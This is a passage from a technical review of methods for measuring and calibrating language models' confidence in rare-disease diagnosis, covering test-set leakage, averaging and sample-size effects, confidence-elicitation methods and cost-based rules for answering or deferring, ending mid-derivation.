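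Jiang and colleagues measured how much leakage helped their phenotype retriever. Without a control for leakage, its recall@1 was 49.4% on ultra-rare diseases and 41.9% on less rare ones, so it seemed to do better on the rarer diseases. They then removed a finding from the correct disease's profile if the patient's own paper was its only source. Recall@1 fell to 25.6% and 31.4%, so the retriever now did worse on the rarer diseases. A stricter control removed every finding that the patient's paper supported, even if other papers supported it too. Recall@1 then fell to 5.2% and 6.1%.

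The true figure for ultra-rare diseases is probably between 5.2% and 25.6%. The stricter control deletes too much, including facts that other papers had established independently. The milder control may delete too little, because a single curator account created 98.7% of the patient records and also wrote many of the disease profiles, so two entries can overlap even when they cite different papers.

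Jiang and colleagues used RareBench as an outside check. On 243 ultra-rare cases from its three independent cohorts, the retriever scored 23.0%, close to the milder control's result. But scores ranged from 0% to 53.8% across the cohorts, so the average is a poor guide to what to expect in any one hospital.

Leakage also affects other programs. When Jiang, Peng and colleagues applied the milder control to 2,227 test patients, recall@1 fell from 44.8% to 12.2% for Phenomizer, an established program that ranks diseases by their findings, and from 48.7% to 17.2% for LIRICAL.

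Any program might do worse with less information, so a comparison on 597 patients controlled for the number of findings removed. Removing the findings that came only from the patient's own paper cut Phenomizer's recall@1 from 42.4% to 19.4%. Removing the same number of similar findings with independent support gave 43.1%. This is good evidence that the overlap, rather than the smaller profile, caused the fall.

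Nobody can apply this control to a finished language model, because removing a case report from its training text would mean training it again. That text probably includes many of the same reports, so comparing the strictly controlled retriever with an uncontrolled language model is unfair to the retriever. Leakage can also make a model look better calibrated than it is. If an overconfident model has memorized some of the published cases, the extra correct answers bring its accuracy closer to its stated confidence, but memorizing those cases will not help it in the same way with new patients.

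Newly collected cases reduce the problem of memorised questions. In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) generated new medical consultations in Chinese, covering general diagnosis rather than rare diseases specifically. Models' accuracy was about 8–15% lower, in relative terms, than on older public tests. GPT-5's accuracy, for instance, fell from 73.8% to 67.7%. But the new cases also included deliberate distractions, such as a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis, so memorisation may explain only part of the fall.

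Some leaks are easier to prevent. A record in Phenopacket Store contains the diagnosis and the gene, and its name includes the source paper's PubMed number. Jiang, Peng and colleagues gave the models only a fixed list of harmless fields, then planted a disease name in the input to confirm that their checking software would catch it. If a model can search the web, testers also need to stop it from finding the original report. If they use some patients to adjust confidence scores and others to test the result, they should keep all patients from one paper in the same group.

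### Averaging over patients or diseases

A few diseases can dominate a test set. In Phenopacket Store, the less rare group has 1,167 patients but only 81 diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1, a well-known genetic condition that causes skin spots and nerve tumours, accounts for 405 of those patients, or 34.7%.

A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose a set has 100 patients, of whom 40 have one famous disease and the other 60 have 20 obscure diseases, three patients each. A model diagnoses 90% of the patients with the famous disease and 10% of those with each obscure one:

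accuracy per patient = (36 + 6) / 100 = 42%

accuracy per disease = (0.90 + 20 × 0.10) / 21 ≈ 14%

If the model gives every answer at 50% confidence, it looks overconfident by 8 percentage points when each patient counts equally and by 36 percentage points when each disease counts equally.

Jiang and colleagues' results change in a similar way. Averaging over diseases instead of patients lowers the small language models' typical accuracy on the less rare group from about 40% to about 10%. Their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases hardly changes, because no disease in that group supplies more than a tenth of the patients. The drop in accuracy from less rare to ultra-rare diseases therefore shrinks to about 2–6-fold. The phenotype retriever's accuracy falls from 31% on less rare diseases to 26% on ultra-rare ones when averaged over patients, but rises from 13% to 23% when averaged over diseases.

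A calibration report should include both the average over patients and the average over diseases, along with the number of patients with each disease. The average over patients would describe a clinic's experience if the set had the same mix of diseases as the clinic, but the mix in Phenopacket Store depends on which papers its curators chose. The average over diseases shows how broad a model's knowledge is, but it gives a disease with one patient as much weight as one with 400.

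### How many independent cases there are

Patients with the same disease are not independent tests, since a model that recognises a disease in one patient will often recognise it in the next. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if success with one patient is unrelated to success with another who has the same disease, and 1 if a model gets either all or none of the patients with each disease right. The design effect is the factor by which this shrinks the useful sample:

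design effect ≈ 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of patients per disease. The ultra-rare sample has 939 patients with 207 diagnoses, so m is about 4.5. Jiang and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.553 and the design effect at 2.91, which leaves 939 / 2.91, or about 322 independent cases. A second method of estimating ρ gave 268 independent cases.

The retriever's recall@1 of 25.6% shows what this does to a 95% confidence interval. The usual approximation is

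p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The interval runs from 22.8% to 28.4% with n = 939 and from 20.8% to 30.4% with n = 322. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the number of patients varies greatly between diseases. When Jiang and colleagues resampled whole diseases instead of using a formula, they got an interval of 17.1% to 33.0% around a slightly different estimate of 24.4%.

The loss matters more for calibration, because measuring it requires dividing the sample further. A calibration plot typically sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence and shows the accuracy in each. With 322 independent cases spread evenly, each bin has about 32. A perfectly calibrated model could then be right anywhere from 66% to 94% of the time in its 80% bin. Treating all 939 patients as independent would suggest a much narrower range, from 72% to 88%.

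Chance also inflates ECE, because the measure ignores the sign of each gap, so random errors can't cancel between bins. With 32 cases in each of ten bins and confidence spread evenly from 5% to 95%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of about 0.06. The difference Boie and colleagues found between Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.094 against 0.060) could easily be due to chance in a set this size. These figures are approximate, since patients with the same disease can fall into different bins. Real confidence scores also tend to cluster at a few values, which leaves some bins nearly empty. Fewer, wider bins give steadier estimates, but errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin and go unnoticed.

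Adding more patients with the same diseases would help little. If ρ is 0.553, 100 patients with one disease provide as much information as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.553), or about 1.8, independent cases. A limited budget is therefore better spent on adding new diseases.

### Common diseases and incomplete records

A test set that contains only rare diseases can't show whether a model suggests them too often, so RarelensBench also includes patients with other diseases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues' screening model identified 77.8% of the patients with rare diseases and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the others. About 82% of the patients it flagged had a rare disease, but that figure depends on the share of all patients in the set who had one, which was 27%.

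Suppose instead that 50 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a rare disease. The same model would correctly flag about 39 of them and wrongly flag 62 of the other 950, so only 39% of its flags would be right. Likewise, a confidence score that is well calibrated on the test set could be far too high at the clinic. Testers should match the clinic's proportion of rare cases or reweight the results to reflect it. They should also take the rare cases and the others from the same sources, because if most rare cases came from published reports and most others from hospital notes, a model could tell them apart by style.

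Every patient in Phenopacket Store has a known diagnosis, so testers need to add unanswerable questions to check whether a model abstains when it should.

The records should also be as incomplete as those doctors have at a first visit. Curators enter findings in Phenopacket Store after the diagnosis, when doctors have already looked for the features that matter. To imitate an earlier stage, Jiang and colleagues deleted 30% of each patient's findings, starting with the most informative. On ultra-rare diseases, recall@1 fell from 25.6% to 16.6% for the retriever and from 18.6% to 5.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning off. The test was deliberately severe, since the findings missing at a real first visit would not be exactly the most useful ones.

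Cutting a record off at a particular visit is more realistic. RarelensBench first provides only the history, the physical examination and basic details such as age, then adds laboratory and imaging results. GPT-5 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57.1% of cases at the first stage and 81.0% at the second. If it had stated 80% confidence at both stages, it would have been overconfident by 23 points at the first stage and well calibrated at the second.

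## How to obtain a confidence estimate from the model

A calibration test needs a confidence figure for every answer, but models don't normally supply one. Researchers can ask the model for a figure, calculate one from the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answer, or check whether it gives the same answer when asked again or whether another program agrees. The methods differ in cost and in how much access to the model they require.

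| Method | Access needed | Model calls per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbalized confidence | Text output | 1 or 2 |
| Token probabilities | Open model, or a provider that supplies the probabilities | 1 |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Text output | Usually 10 or more |
| Semantic entropy | Text output and a way to group answers by meaning | Usually 10 or more, plus the grouping |
| Agreement with a retriever | Text output, a list of findings and a database of disease profiles | 1 |

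### Asking the model

Verbalized confidence takes the least compute to obtain when the prompt asks for it along with the answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025) tested this method in 2024 with nine models, which rated their answers to 2,522 US medical licensing questions from 0 to 100. Every model typically gave a score of 90 or more, whether its answer was right or wrong, and most scores were multiples of 5. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, so the scores were of little use for finding errors.

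Boie and colleagues used a two-step prompt, which requires a second call but lets the model assess a finished answer. Their second prompt was confusing because it asked for the answer's "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant definitely certain. GPT-5 still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.063, while GPT-4o had the highest of the six models at 0.127. But GPT-5 got 91% of the questions right, so it could have achieved an ECE near zero by stating 91% confidence every time, which would not have helped identify its wrong answers.

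For diagnosis, a prompt can ask for several diseases with a confidence for each. *DDX-TRACE* (2026), a test for models that read medical images as well as text, scales the probabilities of four diagnoses so that they add up to 1. This assigns no probability to all four being wrong, and the first diagnosis always gets at least 25%. That would be far too high for a model that rarely lists the right ultra-rare disease. Adding an entry for "some other disease" would fix this.

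Models can also express confidence in words such as "likely" or "high confidence". To calculate ECE, testers must assign a number to each phrase. The numbers they choose change the ECE but not the AUROC, as long as the phrases stay in the same order. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which verbal ratings, like numerical scores, clustered in narrow ranges.

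Software can extract the wrong number from a model's reply. The software for *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) takes the first number in the reply as the confidence, so it would record 3 for "Of 3 possible diseases, I am 85% sure of this one". Asking the model to reply with only its confidence number avoids this error.

Verbalized confidence can also change when the model gets no new information. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, added reworded repeats of one or two exchanges to doctor–patient dialogues given to Llama-3.1. Its verbalized confidence for the same patient varied by an average of 48% of the mean, compared with 24% for agreement among samples and 15% for average token probability.

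### Token probabilities

A model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter and the model gives "B" a probability of 0.62, its confidence in B is 62%.

In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the probability a model assigned to its answer letter was a better confidence estimate than the model's rating of its own answer. This held for all nine models, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87 for the letter's probability. The main practical obstacle to this method is access to token probabilities. The comparison left out Claude and Gemini because their providers did not supply them at the time.

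Disease names are harder to score because they usually take several tokens. Ren and colleagues give the example of a wrong diagnosis, "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which the model wrote as "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". The model gave "Ant" a low probability, but the later tokens were easy to predict from the ones before them. The average probability was therefore high, at 0.754, despite the model's uncertainty at the first token.

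Suppose the first token had a probability of 0.15 and each of the other four had 0.90. The average and the product would then be

average = (0.15 + 4 × 0.90) / 5 = 0.75

product = 0.15 × 0.90⁴ ≈ 0.10

The product of the token probabilities still reflects doubt about the first token, but it penalises long names. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a two-token name scores 0.90 and a ten-token name 0.60. Synonyms can also lower the score, because a model may assign a high total probability to a disease but split it between "aHUS" and "atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome".

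A token probability also differs from a patient's chance of having a disease, which doctors call the pre-test probability when they estimate it before a test. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, turned the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into text. They asked two models whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure, and compared the probabilities of the letters for "yes" and "no". The estimates all lay between 0.323 and 0.337, with a mean AUROC of 0.50. Asking the models for a percentage was no better, with an AUROC of 0.51. A conventional classifier trained on the same records did better on all three conditions.

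The nearly constant estimates had an ECE of 0.07 for sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, but 0.21 to 0.25 for heart failure, which 11% had. The models appeared better calibrated on sepsis only because its frequency was closer to the probability they gave nearly every patient. Both models are now old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. But the study shows why researchers need to check a "yes" probability against patient outcomes before treating it as a risk.

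### Asking the same question again

If a model gives the same diagnosis every time, it is presumably more certain than if its answers vary. To measure this, researchers run the same prompt several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer.

Suppose ten diagnoses sampled from the model for one patient consist of "atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome" four times, "aHUS" three times, "thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura" twice and "lupus" once. A program that compares only the wording finds 40% agreement. If it recognises that the first two names mean the same disease, agreement rises to 70%.

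Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers after grouping them by meaning:

H = −Σ p꜀ ln p꜀

Here p꜀ is the share of samples in group c. For the ten samples,

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

Without merging the synonyms, H would be 1.28. H is 0 if all ten samples agree and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differ, so lower values mean more confidence. Testers have to convert H to a probability before they can calculate ECE. For example, 1 − 0.80/2.30 gives 0.65, but the share of such answers that are right may not be 65%. Some versions also weight each answer by its token probabilities, so testers need access to them.

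Grouping is trivial for multiple-choice answers, but free-text diagnoses need the same kind of name matching as scoring, with the same risk of error on ultra-rare names. Short answers make matching easier, and the prompts for exam cases in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* ask for only the diagnosis. The paper uses its ten samples per case to measure how often the model is right on that case, not how often its answers agree. A model that gives the same wrong diagnosis ten times has 100% agreement and a success rate of zero.

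The main weakness of this method is that it gives high confidence to errors the model makes consistently. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but the model keeps answering flu because flu is so common in its training text. If a patient has an ultra-rare disease that resembles a common one, the model could give the common diagnosis every time and appear perfectly confident.

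Repeated samples can also produce a set of possible answers instead of a score. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, did this with conformal prediction. On questions with known answers, they recorded how many of 20 samples chose the right option, then set a cut-off meant to keep the right option in the set 90% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the set for a new question contained every option that at least 35% of the samples chose. The sets averaged 1.08 options and contained the right one 85.5% of the time, short of the 90% target.

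The set can't include an answer that the model never gives. This would be a severe limit for ultra-rare diseases, where the small models that Jiang and colleagues tested listed the right disease among up to five diagnoses for at most 8.4% of patients.

### Checking the answer against another source

Comparing the model's diagnosis with an independent program's results gives a confidence estimate that doesn't rely only on the model's own output. Jiang and colleagues compared each model's first diagnosis with the ranking from their phenotype retriever. If the retriever also ranks that diagnosis highly, the diagnosis is more likely to be right. The check takes little extra computation, but it requires structured findings and can't support a diagnosis of a disease that has no profile.

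Ren and colleagues' MedConf method works with free text. After the model makes a diagnosis, a search program retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical articles, textbooks and Wikipedia. The model condenses them into a list of expected symptoms and rates the importance of each. It then compares the list with what the patient said, marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted, and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 on that basis.

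For example, a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever may have appendicitis, but the patient hasn't mentioned several of its important symptoms, so the MedConf score is only 30. The score measures whether the patient has given enough information, which agreement among samples can't do. MedConf requires several model calls and depends on finding a reliable description of the disease. For an ultra-rare disease, the search may return one or two case reports of atypical patients.

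### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Testers can split a long reply into claims and score each one separately. Take this sentence:

"Atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome is a genetic disease that lowers the platelet count and damages the kidneys."

It contains three claims, and each has to name the disease so that a scorer can check it alone:

- Atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome is genetic.
- Atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome lowers the platelet count.
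- Atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome damages the kidneys.

The tester can then estimate how confident the model is in each claim by asking it for a rating, or by using a method such as Claim Conditional Probability, which calculates uncertainty from the tokens that make up the claim. Another option is to sample ten more replies and count how many support the claim. But if six replies mention kidney damage and four don't discuss the kidneys, it is unclear whether support is 60% or 100%. Asking "Which organs does atypical hemolytic uremic syndrome damage?" ten times removes the ambiguity, but a reply with ten claims then needs 100 extra calls.

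Finally, an expert or a curated database supplies the right answer for each claim, and the tester calculates ECE and AUROC over claims. The tester also needs to check how replies were split into claims, because turning "trametinib may help" into "trametinib helps" changes the claim. Claims from one reply are not independent. If the model has confused two diseases, most of its claims in that reply may be wrong, so confidence intervals should treat each reply as a group.

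Confidence scores appear to be harder to calibrate for smaller units of text. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found that calibration was worse for individual sentences than for whole reports, even after training to improve it.

### How the methods compare on medical questions

Testoni and Calixto tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties. Five were less common fields, such as occupational therapy, but none was specifically about rare diseases. Semantic entropy, based on ten samples, did best overall. The samples were easy to group because the models chose among four options, even though they wrote out their answers. The table gives results on the six more common specialties for two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

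| Method | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B | ECE, DeepSeek-R1-70B | ECE, s1.1-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.735 | 0.168 | 0.159 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| Features of the reasoning text | 0.793 | 0.769 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.051 | 0.065 |

The third method needs only one call to the model. It counts the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in the reasoning text, and a simple regression turns the three counts into a confidence estimate. Its ECE is low partly because Testoni and Calixto fitted the regression to 40% of the questions with their correct answers, an advantage the other methods lacked. More uses of "Wait" predicted errors in DeepSeek-R1-70B but correct answers in s1.1-32B, so each model needs its own regression. Fitting one for rare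 diseases would require a set of solved cases.

The study is less informative about verbalized confidence, because Testoni and Calixto plot results for it in their main text but write in an appendix that they left it out.

They also applied semantic entropy to GPT-4.1. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 in clinical laboratory science to 0.95 in clinical psychology, except in speech-language pathology, where it was 0.50 and GPT-4.1 got only 31% of the questions right. Every other model did about as badly in that field, including those that scored around 90% in others, which suggests a fault in the questions or the answer key.

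The calibration figures for GPT-4.1 also look wrong. For speech-language pathology, the reported average of ECE and the Brier score is 0.016. But if confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right and accuracy is 31%, the Brier score must be at least 0.31 × 0.69, or about 0.21.

Ren and colleagues got a different ranking when models had to name a diagnosis without answer options. They compared 27 methods on 583 cases and revealed each case in six stages, from a single sentence or exchange to the full record. The table gives the AUROC of MedConf and of the method they selected as best in each category.

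| Model and cases | Token probabilities | Repeated samples | Verbalized confidence | MedConf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1, synthetic dialogues | 0.593 | 0.652 | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1, doctor–patient dialogues | 0.560 | 0.628 | 0.636 | 0.687 |
| Llama-3.1, exam cases | 0.766 | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4.1, synthetic dialogues | Not available | 0.622 | 0.682 | 0.795 |
| GPT-4.1, doctor–patient dialogues | Not available | 0.593 | 0.628 | 0.672 |
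| GPT-4.1, exam cases | Not available | 0.667 | 0.642 | 0.690 |

Of the three standard approaches, verbalized confidence did best on dialogues, while token probabilities or repeated samples did best on exam cases. A method that does best on exam questions may therefore not be the best choice for a chatbot.

MedConf leads in every row, by about 0.05 on average. However, Ren and colleagues developed it, and they report its AUROC for Llama-3.1 on the synthetic dialogues as 0.722 in one table and 0.772 in another, a discrepancy as large as the average lead.

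The reported correlations of up to 0.99 between verbalized confidence and accuracy are weaker evidence of calibration than they seem. Each correlation rests on only six points, one for each amount of information. And if average confidence rose from 85% to 95% while accuracy rose from 10% to 60%, the correlation could be nearly perfect even though the model was still badly overconfident.

Results for newer models are scarce. In *DDX-TRACE*, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for spreading confidence sensibly across diagnoses, at 0.531 and 0.504. Several open and medical models scored below zero. The score is neither an ECE nor an AUROC, so it can't be compared with the figures above.

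### Results on rare diseases

Jiang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on ultra-rare diseases. The table shows how well two signals separated right from wrong first diagnoses.

| Model | AUROC of verbalized confidence | AUROC of agreement with the retriever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.509 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.571 | 0.887 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.777 | 0.852 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.905 | 0.919 |
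| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Not reported | 0.762 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Not reported | 0.764 |

Verbalized confidence was almost useless for the two smallest models and very good for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which scored 0.905. But that model correctly diagnosed only 4.3% of its 901 patients with ultra-rare diseases, so its score depends on about 39 correct answers, some of them for the same disease.

The model was very poorly calibrated despite the good ranking. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.42 on less rare diseases to 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was roughly 83% on the first group and 77% on the second, so its confidence fell by about 6 percentage points while its accuracy fell by 36. These are estimates, because Jiang and colleagues used a looser rule for matching names when they measured confidence.

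Even a good ranking of answers by confidence helps little when so few of the answers are right. Among the 16% of patients for whom Qwen2.5-VL-32B gave its highest confidence scores, only 16% of its diagnoses were correct. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same scores so often that the smallest group they could separate out contained 92% of the patients.

Token probabilities did even worse. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the AUROC of the average token log-probability fell from 0.79 on less rare diseases to 0.36 on ultra-rare ones, where wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. This may be because the model assigns higher probability to familiar disease names, even when the patient has something else. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because it would then fail on less rare diseases, and nobody knows which group a patient's disease belongs to before the diagnosis.

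Agreement with the retriever worked well as a confidence estimate for all four small models. It predicted whether the model was right much better than whether the retriever was right (AUROC 0.919 versus 0.787 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B), so it was not simply identifying easy cases.

Agreement with the retriever was less informative for the DeepSeek models, probably because they solve cases that the retriever can't. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was right about 18% of the time when the retriever's first choice was wrong. Treating disagreement as a sign of error would lower confidence in many of these correct answers, which are the ones where the language model adds most.

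The DeepSeek models' own confidence was much more useful than the small models'. Among the tenth of patients with ultra-rare diseases for whom they were most confident, 69% to 79% of diagnoses were right, depending on the configuration, compared with 16% to 22% overall. These figures were calculated with tied scores resolved in the models' favour. When ties were broken at random, only one of the three configurations still reached 50%.

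The result also depended on having complete findings. When Jiang and colleagues removed 30% of the findings, accuracy in the most confident tenth fell from 76% to about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning off. A confidence score that works on curated records may therefore fail at a patient's first visit.

A study in *NEJM AI* tested verbalized confidence on cases with genetic data. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI gave OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model each patient's findings and a filtered table of genetic variants. According to OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026), the team first used cases that doctors had already solved. The model found the right gene and variant in each of two runs for 48 of 51 cases in one set and for 45 of 57 patients with neuromuscular diseases.

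On the solved cases, the mean minimum confidence (probably the lower score from the two runs) was 85.6 for consistently correct answers and 42.1 for incorrect or unknown ones. The gap is large, but the averages don't show how often a wrong answer had a high score. OpenAI also states that the scores were not calibrated probabilities. The team used these cases to refine its prompts, so the gap may be smaller on new cases.

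The team then used the model on 376 patients whose cases earlier analysis had not solved. Its suggestions led to 18 diagnoses after experts reviewed them and a certified laboratory confirmed the findings. Others had already made seven of these diagnoses, but they were missing from the records the team had reviewed. The reviewers could see the model's confidence, so it may have influenced which suggestions they pursued.

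Right answers were far less common among the unsolved cases, so an answer with the same score would be less likely to be right there. Suppose a cut-off accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. In the set of 51 solved cases, it would accept about 43 right answers and hardly any wrong ones. If the model was right for 18 of the 376 unsolved cases, it would accept about 16 right answers and 36 wrong ones, so only 31% of the accepted answers would be right. The scores could still help experts decide where to look first, which is how the team used them.

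### Choosing a method

The best choice depends on the form of the answer and on what the tester can obtain from the model.

| Task and access | Method to try first | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice questions, token probabilities available | Probability of the answer's letter | Result may not carry over to free text |
| Multiple-choice questions, text output only | Semantic entropy | Consistent errors look certain |
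| Free-text diagnosis, text output only | Two-step verbalized confidence | Clustered scores that change with the wording |
| Diagnosis from a list of findings, small model | Agreement with a retriever | Few answers are right in the first place |
| Diagnosis from a list of findings, large model | Verbalized confidence, with the retriever as a second signal | Missing findings, and doubt about cases only the model can solve |
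| Patient still describing symptoms | Comparison with retrieved symptoms, as in MedConf | Poor descriptions of ultra-rare diseases |
| Long reply to a patient | One score per claim | High cost and errors in splitting |

Average token probability is a poor first choice for rare diseases, even if it does well on a general medical test, because its ranking can reverse, with wrong answers scoring higher than correct ones. Testers should calculate AUROC separately for less rare and ultra-rare diseases before choosing any method. To save money, they can collect ten samples per case once, along with a verbalized score and any available token probabilities, and compare all the methods on those answers. If two samples do nearly as well as ten, the finished system can use two.

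## How to set the rule for answering or deferring

The simplest rule for turning a confidence score into a decision is to accept the model's answer if the score exceeds a threshold and otherwise defer the case to a person. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and a deferral earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

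p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = (1 + k)p − k

This is better than the 0 points for deferring only if

p > k / (1 + k)

If a wrong diagnosis does four times as much harm as a right one does good, k is 4 and the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. The threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 90% when k is 9. In the tests that reward guessing, k is 0, so the threshold is 0%.

The rule goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow, who used a different scale, with a penalty of 1 for an error, 0 for a right answer and c for a deferral. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) explains that the two versions agree when c is 1 minus the threshold. With an 80% threshold, a deferral is therefore a fifth as bad as an error. Clinicians may find it easier to judge that ratio than to choose a value for k.

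*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) assumes that a system checking scientific claims incurs no penalty for abstaining, and that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting one. In medicine, deferral is rarely harmless, because a patient who has waited years for a diagnosis may have to wait longer. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and a deferral loses d points, the confidence threshold for answering is (k − d)/(1 + k). With k = 4, a deferral penalty of one point lowers the threshold from 80% to 60%.

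Using a single k also means treating all errors as equally harmful. Jiang and colleagues graded the 58 errors their phenotype retriever made among the 200 patients for whom it was most confident. In 15 cases, the suggested disease would have led to the same genetic test as the true one. For example, the retriever returned postaxial polydactyly for a patient with Greig cephalopolysyndactyly, and both involve the gene GLI3. But in 7 of these 15 cases, one disease was dominant and the other recessive, so the family would have received the wrong estimate of the risk to other relatives. In another 41 cases, the suggested disease was unrelated to the true one.

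Jiang and colleagues also write that most of the errors point to the right medical work-up, and cite a figure of 73%. That figure seems to include the correct answers, because the 142 correct diagnoses plus the 4 errors that share a causative gene make 146, or 73% of 200.

The formula only works if p is a well-calibrated probability. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's confidence on ultra-rare diseases averaged roughly 77%, but only about 4% of its diagnoses were right, so comparing its stated confidence with an 80% threshold would be meaningless. Developers first need to use solved cases to convert the scores to probabilities or to measure accuracy above each possible cut-off.

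### Coverage and selective accuracy

A rule's coverage is the share of all cases that it answers, and its selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. Many papers report selective risk, which is 1 minus selective accuracy. A risk–coverage table shows how selective risk and coverage change as the rule becomes less strict.

Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients and gives well-calibrated confidence scores. It makes 20 diagnoses at 95% confidence and gets 19 right, 20 at 85% with 17 right, 20 at 70% with 14 right, and 40 at 25% with 10 right. The last column uses k = 4.

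| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Right / answered | Selective accuracy | Selective risk | Total score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 20% | 19 / 20 | 95% | 5% | 19 − 4 × 1 = 15 |
| 85% | 40% | 36 / 40 | 90% | 10% | 36 − 4 × 4 = 20 |
| 70% | 60% | 50 / 60 | 83% | 17% | 50 − 4 × 10 = 10 |
| 25% | 100% | 60 / 100 | 60% | 40% | 60 − 4 × 40 = −100 |

The best rule accepts answers down to 85%, as the formula predicts. Also accepting the answers at 70% halves the score, even though selective accuracy, at 83%, is still above the 80% threshold. The threshold has to apply to each answer, because the average can stay above it even when a group of the accepted answers does more harm than good.

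Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give a handy identity that links the columns. On the scale used here, it becomes

average score = (1 + k) × coverage × (selective accuracy − threshold)

For the second row, the score is 5 × 0.40 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.20 points per patient, or 20 for all 100. A rule that defers every case scores zero, so any rule with a selective accuracy below the threshold is worse than not using the model's answers.

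### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A developer can state the threshold in the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain, or apply the threshold to a confidence score afterwards. The main tests of these options used general factual questions, not medical ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, stated the scoring rule in the prompts for 4,326 short questions. They tested four leading models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often when the confidence threshold for answering was higher. But when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 75% or 90%, all four would have scored better by abstaining every time.

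Smaller models hardly responded to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points.

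Moon also told the models how likely their own answer was to be right, so they didn't have to estimate it. Their decisions still barely changed with the threshold. A high abstention rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is following the stated rule, and testers should try several thresholds on the same questions.

An external rule avoids this problem because raising the threshold can never increase coverage. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, calibrated the probability it gave to "yes", and accepted only answers above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, average coverage was 46% and accuracy on accepted answers was 71%; at 75%, they were 17% and 82%; and at 90%, they were 4% and 89%. These results depended on calibrating the probabilities with questions from the same collections as the test questions.

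### The limit set by overall accuracy

A rule for answering or deferring can select among a model's answers but can't correct them. Jiang and colleagues use this limit to check whether a target is achievable before comparing confidence scores.

Suppose a model is right on a share p of all N cases, and a rule answers a share c of them. The answered group has cN cases. It can't contain more than the pN right answers that exist, and it can't contain more right answers than cases. Dividing both limits by cN gives

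selective accuracy ≤ min(1, p / c)

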